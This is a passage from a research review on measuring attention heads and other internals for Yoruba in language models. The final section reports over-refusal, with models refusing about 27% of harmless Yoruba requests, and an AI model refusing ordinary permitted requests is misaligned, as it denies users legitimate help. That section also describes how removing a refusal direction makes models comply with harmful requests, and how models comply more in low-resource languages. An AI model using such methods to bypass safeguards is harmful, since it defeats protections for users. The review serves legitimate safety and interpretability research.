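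The prompt can also lower a score. On the English version of AfriMMLU, Lugha-Llama scored 65.4% in Buzaaba and colleagues' tests, which included five examples in the prompt, but 31.8% in the *AfroBench* results. A researcher should therefore choose among several prompts by testing them on the intact model with a separate set of questions, then use the chosen prompt for every ablation.

### Understanding a prompt

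Multiple-choice scores can overstate how well a model follows Yoruba. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), native speakers judged whether responses showed genuine understanding of a prompt. An answer in English counted if it addressed what the prompt said. Llama 3.1 8B had a comprehension rate of 0.82 in English and 0.08 in Yoruba, or about 10 of the 120 sampled responses. Qwen3 32B's rate in Yoruba was also 0.08, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 0.31.

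The English rates need careful interpretation. GPT-4o mini scored only 0.50 in English, compared with 0.72 in Yoruba, perhaps because the raters sometimes counted a refusal as a failure to understand. Refusals cannot explain Llama 3.1 8B's result in Yoruba, because it refused none of the Yoruba prompts.

Qwen3 32B's 0.08 is hard to reconcile with its 25.7% on the ten-option test, which is well above chance. The test included five solved examples and a list of answers to choose from, whereas Anyanwu and colleagues gave the model only a request. Technical terms and numbers may also have helped it answer the test questions. Before claiming that a head matters for understanding Yoruba, a researcher should therefore use open-ended questions to confirm that the model understands the language.

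### How fragility can look like specialisation

Measuring a head's effect can go wrong when a model does better than guessing but is still weak in the language, as with Swahili. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered 13.27% of the Swahili questions in MMLU-ProX correctly before any masking, about 3 points above chance. Masking the top 25 retrieval heads reduced this to 3.27%. In English, the same masking reduced the score from 43.59% to 17.03%.

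Whether the heads seem more important for English or Swahili depends on how the loss is measured. English lost more points (26.6 compared with 10.0), but Swahili lost a larger share of its score (75% compared with 61%). Neither comparison is sound, because at most about 3 of the 10 points Swahili lost can reflect lost knowledge. A model that knew nothing but still chose an option would have scored about 10%, so the rest of the fall probably means that the model stopped giving usable answers.

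School mathematics seems a better test, because Llama solved nearly half of the Swahili problems with no heads masked. But masking 50 random heads reduced accuracy far more in Swahili than in English, and smaller random sets show the same pattern. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after masking random heads or the same number of top-ranked retrieval heads.

| Heads masked | English (73.2% intact) | Swahili (48.0% intact) | Extra fall in Swahili |
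|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 0.8 | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| 15 retrieval | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| 25 random | 4.0 | 20.8 | 16.8 |
| 25 retrieval | 17.2 | 29.2 | 12.0 |
| 50 random | 6.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 |
| 50 retrieval | 52.4 | 44.0 | −8.4 |

Subtracting the fall for 25 random heads from the fall for 25 retrieval heads leaves 8.4 points in Swahili and 13.2 in English, which suggests that the retrieval heads matter more for English. Without this subtraction, the falls for the retrieval heads are 29.2 points in Swahili and 17.2 in English, which would look like evidence that they matter more for Swahili. The gap between the two languages was even wider for the random heads.

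These random results are also very uncertain. Patel and colleagues do not state how many random sets they tested, but they seem to have tested only one of each size. All 24 of their random-head results for mathematics, across two models and four languages, correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 250, which averages over several sets would rarely do. The 15 random heads in the test where Swahili fell by 19.6 points may therefore have included one or two important ones, and a different 15 might have lowered the score only slightly.

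In the same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, masking 50 random heads lowered accuracy by 17.2 points in English but only 2.0 in Swahili. The intact model solved only 6.4% of the Swahili problems, so its accuracy could not have fallen by more than 6.4 points. Concluding from the small drop that Qwen's Swahili is robust would be the opposite mistake.

Llama may have been so fragile in Swahili because it scored correct tokens only slightly higher than wrong ones. A disturbance that narrows the gap between the correct token and the next-highest one by 2 points before the softmax changes which token comes first if the gap was 1 point, but not if it was 5. A worked solution also involves many tokens, and one wrong number can spoil the answer. Masking almost any heads could then harm the weaker language more, even if no head is specific to that language.

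### Controls for a weak language

To separate fragility from specialisation, a researcher can ablate the same random sets of heads when testing each language and, for each set, subtract the harm in English from the harm in Yoruba. At least 99 random sets, drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, give a distribution of the gap that fragility alone produces. If the heads selected for Yoruba are specialised, their gap should be wider than nearly all the gaps in this distribution.

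This control works only if the model's scores in both languages are high enough for a drop to show. Like any random control, it also cannot rule out that the selected heads are important in general. The researcher should therefore repeat the test with heads selected for another language in which the model is about as weak, such as Igbo if its scores are similar. If ablating the Igbo heads harms Yoruba as much as ablating the Yoruba heads does, there is no case for calling either set language-specific.

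To test fragility more directly, a researcher could match the questions by difficulty, choosing English questions for which the intact model assigns about the same probability to the correct answer as it does in Yoruba. If random ablation then harms both languages equally, the earlier difference came from the model's confidence. A gap that remains on matched questions is better evidence of something particular to Yoruba, although the questions may still differ in subject matter.

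### Loss and bits per byte

The loss on running text is the safest starting point, because even a weak model usually predicts some Yoruba tokens better than chance, and its loss can rise a long way. But perplexity per token is a poor basis for comparing languages, because high token fertility divides the same content into many small predictions. Bits per byte puts the total loss over the length of the text in bytes instead:

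$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{B} = \frac{T\,\mathcal{L}}{B\ln 2}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *B* is the number of UTF-8 bytes, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss per token, computed with natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss to bits.

In an invented example, an English passage has 500 bytes and 120 tokens, with a loss of 2.5 per token. Its Yoruba translation has 700 bytes and 350 tokens, with a loss of 1.5 per token. Perplexity is 12.2 in English and 4.5 in Yoruba, which suggests that the model is much better at Yoruba, but bits per byte are 0.87 in English and 1.08 in Yoruba, which suggests that it is better at English.

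Bits per byte has a disadvantage in Yoruba, because tone marks and underdots take extra bytes, and some letters take more bytes in NFD than in NFC. Adding predictable bytes to a text lowers its bits per byte even if the model is no better at predicting the words. Researchers should therefore choose one encoding before calculating the measure.

Parallel text allows total losses to be compared for the same content, without choosing a denominator such as tokens or bytes. If removing a set of heads adds 6 bits to the total loss on a Yoruba sentence and 2 bits to the total loss on its English translation, the removal does three times as much harm in Yoruba. Comparisons within Yoruba don't need parallel text.

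A low loss on Yoruba text does not show what the model has learned, because it may come from common letter sequences, repeated names and copied phrases. A head whose removal raises the loss may therefore have little to do with grammar or meaning. Researchers can compare the language model with a simple model, trained on other Yoruba text, that predicts each character from the previous four or five. If the language model barely beats the simple one, they should claim only that the selected heads help predict written Yoruba.

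### Log-probability of the correct answer

The log-probability of the correct answer can change even when the model is too weak for its accuracy to change. Huang used log-probability for this reason in an audit of GPT-2 and found an effect on addition problems that the model never solved. The same sensitivity could help in studying Yoruba, but the results are easy to misread.

Suppose a model gives each of the four options A to D a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. It does not favour the correct option. After an ablation, each option has a probability of 0.10. The log-probability of the correct answer has fallen by 0.69, but the model is no worse at distinguishing the correct option from the others. The removed heads helped it answer with one of the four letters.

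Comparing the correct option with the wrong ones avoids this mistake. The log-probability of the correct option minus the average for the wrong options is zero both before and after this ablation. If this difference, averaged across questions, is close to zero in the intact model, the questions cannot be used to show that a head carries the knowledge needed to answer them.

Keeping only the questions that the intact model answers correctly does not solve the problem either. Of Llama's 154 correct answers on AfriMMLU, about 115 would be lucky guesses. Removing any heads could change those guesses, so accuracy on these questions would probably fall even if the heads were useless.

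A better filter is to ask each question four times, moving the correct answer to a different position each time, and keep only the questions the model gets right every time. If the model guessed independently each time, a question would pass this filter with probability 1 in 256, so about two of the 461 questions that Llama could only guess at would pass. The few dozen remaining questions would include fewer lucky guesses but would be too few to detect small effects, which is another reason to prefer a stronger model and a larger test.

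### BERTScore and the XL-Sum test

Researchers can repeat Liu and colleagues' summarization experiment in Yoruba because the XL-Sum dataset includes the language. *AfroBench* reports that XL-Sum has at least 500 test articles for each language it uses, enough to match the size of the original experiment.

Scoring is difficult because BERTScore takes its word representations from another language model, so it depends on how well that model represents Yoruba. *AfroBench* warns that such metrics cover too few languages for many of its translation tests, so it scores those tests by matching words and character sequences instead. It still uses BERTScore for summaries.

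Its results suggest that BERTScore can miss large differences in ability. Averaged over African languages, Llama 3 8B had a BERTScore of 66.2 on summarization and GPT-4o had 66.5. On translation into African languages, Llama's score was less than half of GPT-4o's (15.9 compared with 35.1). Llama may be better at summarizing than at translating, but the nearly equal summarization scores are a reason to be cautious about BERTScore.

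BERTScore also lacks an obvious floor. Two unrelated pieces of Yoruba news share common words and a style, so they will not score zero. Shuffling the summaries among the articles and scoring them again would show how high a summary scores merely for being in Yoruba. If the intact model scores 66 and the shuffled summaries score 62, the content lost through an ablation can lower the score by only 4 points.

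AfriCOMET, a learned metric for translation, is better validated for Yoruba because its developers compared it with human ratings that included Yoruba translations. This supports using it for ordinary translations, but doesn't show that it can score summaries or the broken text a model may produce after heads are removed.

### Identifying the output language

Some experiments require checking whether the model has answered in Yoruba. The obvious tool is a dedicated classifier such as AfroLID, which Adebara and colleagues describe as covering 517 African languages. General language models are a poor substitute. On the Sahara test of those 517 languages, the best of 13 models identified only 20.6% correctly. On an easier test with fewer languages, Azime and colleagues report average accuracies of 63% to 80% on African languages for three models.

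Even a perfect language classifier would count some failures as successes. Anyanwu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated a Yoruba prompt word for word instead of answering it. The classifier would correctly label that output as Yoruba, although the model had not shown that it could write any. Researchers should remove text copied from the prompt before classifying the language, and record empty or repetitive answers separately.

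The language classifier's accuracy on ordinary web pages may also differ from its accuracy on ablated output, which can be very short, mix English with Yoruba or omit tone marks. A Yoruba reader should label a few hundred outputs from both the intact and the ablated model, and the researcher should report the classifier's errors for each. Otherwise, an ablation that only makes the Yoruba less well formed could seem to change the output language.

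### Language models as judges

A language model could also grade the content of an answer, but only if it is competent in Yoruba. The retrieval-head study used Qwen3-235B to classify wrong answers. One author independently classified 50 of them and agreed with the model on 78%. They agreed more often on whether an answer was incoherent or merely lacked information, in 37 of 40 cases (92.5%).

That check seems to have included no Swahili, although one of the most striking results was in that language. With retrieval heads masked in Qwen2.5-7B, the judge attributed 84% of Swahili errors on MMLU-ProX to incoherent text, compared with 10% of English errors. The contrast may be real, but a judge that is weak in Swahili could also mistake unusual or clumsy sentences for incoherent text.

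A judge of Yoruba output must at least understand Yoruba, which the comprehension rates measure. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.92, so it is a more plausible judge than the open models that Anyanwu and colleagues tested. But grading grammar or noticing a wrong tone mark takes more skill than understanding a request. No judge in these studies has had its grades of ablated output checked against those of Yoruba speakers.

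Native speakers are the best judges. Two could rate 100 responses from the intact model, 100 from the model with the selected heads removed, and 100 from the model with a random set of heads removed. The responses should be in mixed order, and the raters should not know which version produced each one. They should rate comprehension, correctness and fluency separately, because a head may affect only one of them. How often the raters agree would also show how clear the categories are.

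### The shortage of prompts for patching

Benchmarks can show that removing heads lowers performance, but finding out what the heads do usually requires activation patching. This works best with pairs of prompts that have the same number of tokens and differ in one feature. Researchers have many such pairs for English. For example, changing "the key" to "the keys" should change the next word from "is" to "are", and changing the time of an event should change "walk" to "walked".

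Yoruba verbs do not change to agree with their subjects, so translating an English agreement test into Yoruba removes the difference the test depends on. Yoruba verbs also have no past-tense ending. Separate words before the verb express future time, continuing action or completion.

MultiBLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs in 101 languages, does not solve this problem. Its pairs test whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject, but ordinary Yoruba verbs do not change form to show agreement. The Universal Dependencies collection includes a Yoruba treebank, a set of sentences with hand-labelled grammatical structure. It contains only a few hundred sentences, from the Bible and Wikipedia, so it can supply examples of constructions but not a large, varied test. MasakhaPOS adds news sentences with a part-of-speech label on every word, which would help researchers find sentences of a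 given form.

The future marker *yóò*, which Yoruba grammars describe as coming before the verb, offers one way to build new pairs:

| Prompt | Possible continuation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lọ́la, Adé | yóò ra ọkọ̀ | Tomorrow, Ade will buy a vehicle |
| Lánàá, Adé | ra ọkọ̀ | Yesterday, Ade bought a vehicle |

Only the word for the day differs between the prompts. If the model processes this word correctly, it should give *yóò* a higher probability after *lọ́la* ("tomorrow") than after *lánàá* ("yesterday"). Both words take eight bytes in NFC, but a tokenizer may split them differently, so the researcher should check every pair and discard those with unequal token counts. If *yóò* is split into several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Yoruba has other ways to express the future, including *máa*, so the test should include those too.

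Suppose the log-probability of *yóò* is −2 after "tomorrow" and −6 after "yesterday". A researcher copies one head's output from the "tomorrow" run into the "yesterday" run, and the log-probability rises to −5. That head has restored a quarter of the 4-point difference. If the two original values were −4.0 and −4.1, a change of only 0.05 would count as restoring half the difference. Researchers should therefore confirm that the intact model shows a clear difference across many names, verbs and time expressions before they copy any head's output.

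A successful patch would show that a head carries information about time in Yoruba, but the head might do the same in other languages. Running the same experiment in English, with "Tomorrow, Ade" and "Yesterday, Ade", would show whether the head also promotes "will". A Yoruba speaker should check that every sentence is natural and that the continuations are the ones people would use.

Weaker models may pass a simpler test that only requires copying a name. After *Adé àti Olú lọ sí ọjà. Adé fún* ("Ade and Olu went to the market. Ade gave"), the model should give *Olú* a higher probability than *Adé*. Replacing the second *Adé* with *Olú* makes *Adé* the correct answer. This Yoruba equivalent of the Mary and John task would be a useful check that patching works on Yoruba prompts. It probably won't reveal heads specific to Yoruba, because models seem to use much the same heads to copy names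 in different languages.

Restoring tone marks is closer to a task that depends on Yoruba itself. *AfroBench* includes 1,558 Yoruba sentences with their marks and accents removed for the model to restore. Researchers could use the sentences in which context determines which of two marked forms is correct, such as *ọkọ́* ("hoe") and *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle"), and compare the model's probabilities for the two forms. The overall score is less suitable because a model that copied the unmarked sentence would still get many characters right.

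## What is known about African languages inside language models

A search found no studies that score or ablate individual attention heads for Yoruba, although some may exist. The closest work either examines heads in other languages or examines Yoruba and other African languages with methods that do not isolate heads. This work is still useful for studying why models perform poorly in Yoruba. A model may have separate components for Yoruba that were trained on too little text to work well. Alternatively, it may process Yoruba with the same components as English, but they work less well on Yoruba. In that case, there may be few Yoruba-specific heads.

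### A Swahili head and the late heads of Llama 3.1

The head in XLM-R that had a positive Shapley value only for Swahili is the closest thing to a language-specific head for an African language. In one example from Held and Yang, it linked the endings of *huishi* and *ninaishi*, two forms of the Swahili verb for "live". They also found that every token attended mainly to the separator markers in 56% of Swahili inputs, compared with an average of 41% in the other languages, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Earlier researchers took such attention to separators as a sign that a head's learned pattern does not apply.

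By that measure, the head was idle more often in Swahili than elsewhere. That could explain why the head did little harm in Swahili, but not why its value there was positive. One example of linked verb endings is not enough to establish what the head does.

Banerjee and colleagues compared the locations of heads for better- and worse-resourced languages, none of them African. They ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 8B by average indirect effect on five translated tasks. The strongest heads were roughly in layers 12 to 20 for English, Chinese, Spanish, German, French, Hindi, Arabic, Thai and Bulgarian. For the low-resource languages, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, they were in layers 28 to 31, the last layers of the model. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) reports the same locations, but it is a doctoral thesis that includes this study, so it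 is not independent confirmation.

Liu and colleagues found most of their high-scoring heads in the lower layers. The choice of languages cannot explain the difference between the studies, because both include English, Chinese, German, Spanish, Hindi and Thai. The models differ, but the difference in how the studies score heads probably matters more. LAHIS favours heads that affect the prediction of running text, and a change in an early layer affects everything after it. The average indirect effect mainly reflects information about the task, so neither location is simply where the model represents a language.

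The top heads for Tamil, Bengali and Telugu could be in late layers because the model performs poorly in these languages. Restoring a middle head's output helps only if the later layers can turn the information into the right word. If they do this badly in Telugu, the middle heads will score low, and heads near the output, which affect the answer more directly, will rank highest. The ranking may also be mostly noise, because 20 heads will always make the top 20, even when the model cannot do the task and every score is near zero. All three languages also have their own scripts, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of scarce text from those of spelling and tokenization. It gives little basis for predicting where the top heads would be for Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet.

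Banerjee and colleagues' safety results suggest that the choice of language mattered less than the term "language-specific" implies. They reduced harmful answers by altering the output weights of 512 of the model's 1,024 heads. Lists that each include half the heads would overlap heavily between any two languages even by chance. They also tried a single list for all languages. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers Llama gave on XSafety, a multilingual safety test.

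| Languages | Original model | Each language's own heads | One shared list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 11.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Tamil, Bengali and Telugu | 12.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement came without using a separate list for each language. This fits shared mechanisms better than separate ones, but a change in the answers to harmful requests is weak evidence about which heads process a language.

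### Shared heads that retrieve the wrong fact

In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue more directly for shared heads. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions that take two steps to answer, such as naming the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian.

The researchers used attribution patching and found that seven of the ten most important heads were the same for English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Many of the important neurons were also shared, including some that represented the United States in several languages. In the Anna Faris example, one shared head attended to information about America in English and about Canada in Italian. When the researchers strengthened the "America" neurons and suppressed the "Canada" ones, the Italian answer changed to "Washington", so the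 model had the fact but had not used it.

Removing the 40 most important heads reduced accuracy on a set of such questions from 87% to almost zero, while removing random heads had little effect. To test whether the important heads also cause the errors in weaker languages, Sun and colleagues trained only these 40 heads on 2,000 Japanese examples that the model had got wrong but had answered correctly in English. Average accuracy on new questions in eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%.

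Two details of this result weaken the explanation. Training the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead raised the average to 17.6%, about two thirds as large a gain, so much of the improvement did not depend on choosing the important heads. English also improved, from 23.0% to 27.4%, more than any other language except Japanese, so the gap between English and each of the other six languages grew. If the training had mainly repaired faulty routing in weaker languages, the gap should have shrunk.

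The study is still good evidence that a model can store a fact and fail to use it in another language. But none of the study's languages was African, and Italian text is plentiful. In Yoruba, the same wrong answer might mean that the model did not understand the question. A researcher could check this by asking the model to translate the question into English. If it translates the question correctly and can answer it in English, but still fails in Yoruba, faulty routing becomes a plausible explanation.

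### Grammatical information in six African languages

Researchers can use probes to check whether a model contains information before asking whether it uses that information badly. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal vector for that word. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, trained probes for Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Nigerian Pidgin on each layer of seven masked models, an older type of model that learns by filling in missing words.

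A probe can do well by memorising which words are usually verbs, even if the model has learned no grammar. Aduah and Meyer therefore created a control task in which they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained another probe to predict these labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

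In AfroXLMR-large, a model adapted to 17 African languages, the best layer had a selectivity of 42.5 points for isiXhosa, between 16 and 27 for four other languages, and 7.6 for Igbo. In AfriBERTa, selectivity for Igbo was slightly below zero, even though the model was trained on Igbo. This is discouraging for Yoruba because Igbo is its closest relative among the six languages tested. Aduah and Meyer suggest that Igbo scored low because related languages make up a small share of the models' training data.

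Word structure may explain part of the difference. isiXhosa builds long words from many parts, so many words in the test set will not appear in the training set, and a probe cannot have memorised their random labels. Igbo words change form much less, which makes the control task easier and lowers selectivity. Yoruba words also change form little, so low selectivity for Yoruba would not necessarily mean that the model encoded little grammar. Removing tone marks would make the problem worse by giving different words the same spelling.

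Comparing models on one language avoids this problem. AfroXLMR-large is XLM-R-large with further training on African languages, but not on Luganda. Its selectivity for Luganda was still higher than XLM-R-large's, at 27.0 points compared with 20.0. The accuracy of probes for news topics also rose, from 61.8% to 74.5%. Adapting XLM-R to only four southern African languages, which are Bantu languages like Luganda, had a similar effect. This is evidence that related languages share some representations. However, a probe can show only that a layer contains information, not which heads put it there or whether the model uses it to predict words.

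### Yoruba vectors that are hard to tell apart

Yoruba was one of 30 languages that Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, compared in nine open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They measured how similar a model's internal vectors are for different tokens of the same language. If $\theta_n$ is the angle between the two vectors in the *n*th of *N* = 1,000 random pairs of tokens, the average cosine similarity is

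$$\frac{\cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2 + \ldots + \cos\theta_N}{N}$$

Two vectors score 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A high average means that the model's representations of a language lie within a narrow range of directions.

Languages with less text on the web generally had more crowded vectors. The rank correlation between the amount of text and cosine similarity was −0.95 in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but only −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B, which is also the stronger model in African languages. Meyer and Buys place Yoruba in the second-lowest of five groups by amount of text.

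Crowding might help explain why almost any ablation can damage a weak language, because similar vectors tend to produce similar scores for the right and wrong tokens. But it does not seem to be a major cause of poor performance. Meyer and Buys trained each model further on ten African languages, one at a time, with and without a penalty for high cosine similarity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity in the final layer fell by 0.20 with the penalty and 0.02 without it. The average score on the IrokoBench tests was 25.1% with the penalty and 25.0% without it. Llama may have scored too low for the tests to show a benefit, but Gemma 3 12B scored well above chance and also gained only 0.1 points from the penalty.

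Tokenization could produce some of the crowding. If the tokenizer splits Yoruba into a small set of common fragments, a random pair will more often contain the same fragment twice, and the two vectors will probably be similar. Amharic, the only language of the 30 in the Ge'ez script, did not follow the general pattern, which also suggests that the writing system matters. Either separate or shared machinery could produce crowded vectors, so the results are compatible with both.

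### Features and neurons

Researchers can measure sharing more directly by using sparse autoencoders to count how many of a model's features are active in only one language. *Inside Tiny Aya*, a blog post from Cohere Labs' open-science programme, reports this count for Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model designed for more than 70 languages. The team trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on one late layer of each of the model's four versions. They ran about 1,000 parallel sentences from FLORES-200 through the model in each of 61 languages.

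In the version meant for all regions, about 76% of the features were universal, meaning they were active across many languages and scripts. About 6% were specific to a script, 1.4% were specific to a language, and the rest were mixed. Of the 226 language-specific features, 93 were for Irish. Forty of the 61 languages had at most one.

The first count was very different, with 941 language-specific features, 752 of them Irish. Far more features were active on an average Irish token than on tokens of other languages, so features that respond to many kinds of input seemed to prefer Irish. The researchers corrected for this by giving each language the same total activity before comparing them. A study of heads has a similar problem if scores are generally higher in one language, as LAHIS scores may be when the text is noisy.

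Yoruba also had unusually many active features, about 218 per token compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. The researchers found no sign that fine tokenization caused the overall pattern. Across the 61 languages, the rank correlation between the number of active features and how finely the tokenizer splits the text was −0.16. They do not claim to know what the difference means. The model might do more processing for Yoruba, represent the same information several times, or have representations that the autoencoder can rebuild only from many weak features. Errors in the Yoruba part of FLORES could also play a role.

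These results suggest that languages share machinery, but a feature active in many languages may not have the same function in each. The exact percentages also depend on the threshold at which a feature counts as active, and the autoencoders ran with about 140 active features per token instead of the 64 used in training. The version of Tiny Aya for Africa and West Asia had no more language-specific features than the others, but this is weak evidence about African languages because the autoencoders' training text did not include Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa or Zulu.

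An active feature also does not show that the model is competent in a language. In 30 answers that Tiny Aya wrote to Thai prompts, the activity of Thai features had almost no correlation with answer quality (0.05), though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate relationship. In one fluent answer, the model described the former royal capital Ayutthaya as an Indian television actress, and its Thai features were active as usual.

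Researchers usually interpret a feature by having a language model label it based on the text that activates it most. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) proposes a test of whether such labels hold outside English, using the published features of Google's Gemma models. If a feature tracks meaning, its label should still fit when the same sentence appears in another language or script. Cohere Labs found that many labels failed a simpler check. For example, a Tamil token most strongly activated a feature labelled "Japanese politeness". A Yoruba speaker should therefore check any label before a researcher uses it to explain what a head or feature does in Yoruba.

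Activity can also be misleading when the model processes the text poorly. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, warn that such text may activate neurons that deal with unfamiliar or noisy input, which a researcher could easily mistake for language-specific neurons. To avoid this, they used word pairs that the model could already translate correctly. When Llama 3 translated French words into Swahili, its internal states in the middle layers were close to the correct English words, which suggests that the translation passed through representations shared with English. The finding applies only to words the model translates well. A Yoruba study could take the same precaution by scoring attention heads on such words as well as on running text, and checking whether the same heads score highest on both.

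### Refusing harmful requests in Yoruba

Experiments on refusal go further than the studies of features and geometry because they change a model's internal state while it processes Yoruba. Models that refuse harmful requests in English often comply with the same requests in Yoruba. Researchers found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal states largely controls refusal. They can estimate this direction by subtracting the model's average state on harmless prompts from its average state on harmful ones. Adding the direction makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model comply.

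In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) took the refusal direction from English prompts and imposed it on the residual stream while models processed Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. The method increased refusals in all four languages in experiments on two Llama models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. It failed in Arabic on every model, even though Arabic has far more training text than Yoruba. The ICML conference abstract states as fact that the refusal mechanism is present but fails to activate in the African languages. The other version of the paper says only that the results suggest this.

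If adding a direction makes a model refuse a Yoruba request, the later layers can turn that direction into a refusal, but this does not show that the model had recognised the request as harmful. On Llama-3-8B, the main version of the method made the model refuse every harmless prompt as well, which requires no recognition of harm. The results for Mistral and Qwen are better evidence of recognition, because the method restored refusals while doing little damage to answers to legitimate requests. Those two models must still have distinguished harmful prompts from legitimate ones in some way.

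*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) provides evidence that this distinction exists in Yoruba. The paper argues that models represent harmfulness in low-resource languages but do not act on it. It reports average refusal rates for six languages and for the five other than Yoruba, so the rates for Yoruba can be calculated if each language counts equally. For example, the original models refused 9.9% of harmless requests across all six languages and 6.5% without Yoruba, which gives a rate for Yoruba of 6 × 9.9 − 5 × 6.5, or about 27%.

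| Requests refused | Yoruba (calculated) | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, original models | 44% | 44% |
| Harmless, original models | 27% | 7% |
| Harmful, with the paper's method | 70% | 67% |
| Harmless, with the paper's method | 28% | 10% |

The original models refused harmful requests as often in Yoruba as in the other languages, but they refused four times as many harmless requests in Yoruba. Saying that refusal "fails to activate" in Yoruba therefore leaves out these unnecessary refusals. The models may refuse when they do not understand a prompt, or the translations may have made some harmless requests sound suspicious. The paper checked the translations only by translating them back into English, which cannot show whether the Yoruba was natural.

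With the paper's method, refusals of harmful Yoruba requests rose by 26 points, while refusals of harmless ones barely changed. If the method brought out a distinction the models already made, rather than teaching them a new one, this is the best evidence so far of shared machinery that works badly in Yoruba.

Refusal directions can transfer from one language to another but not back. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the English direction worked in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik, where the models' safety training had little effect, did not work reliably in any language. Failing to find a refusal direction from Yoruba prompts would therefore not show that models use a separate mechanism for Yoruba.

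None of these experiments identifies the heads involved, but researchers could do so with the same prompts. They could measure how much each head contributes to the English refusal direction, first on harmful English prompts and then on Yoruba translations that the model has been shown to understand. Smaller contributions from the same heads in Yoruba would suggest a shared mechanism that responds weakly to Yoruba. If different heads contributed in Yoruba, and removing them reduced refusals much more in Yoruba than in English, that would be evidence of separate mechanisms.
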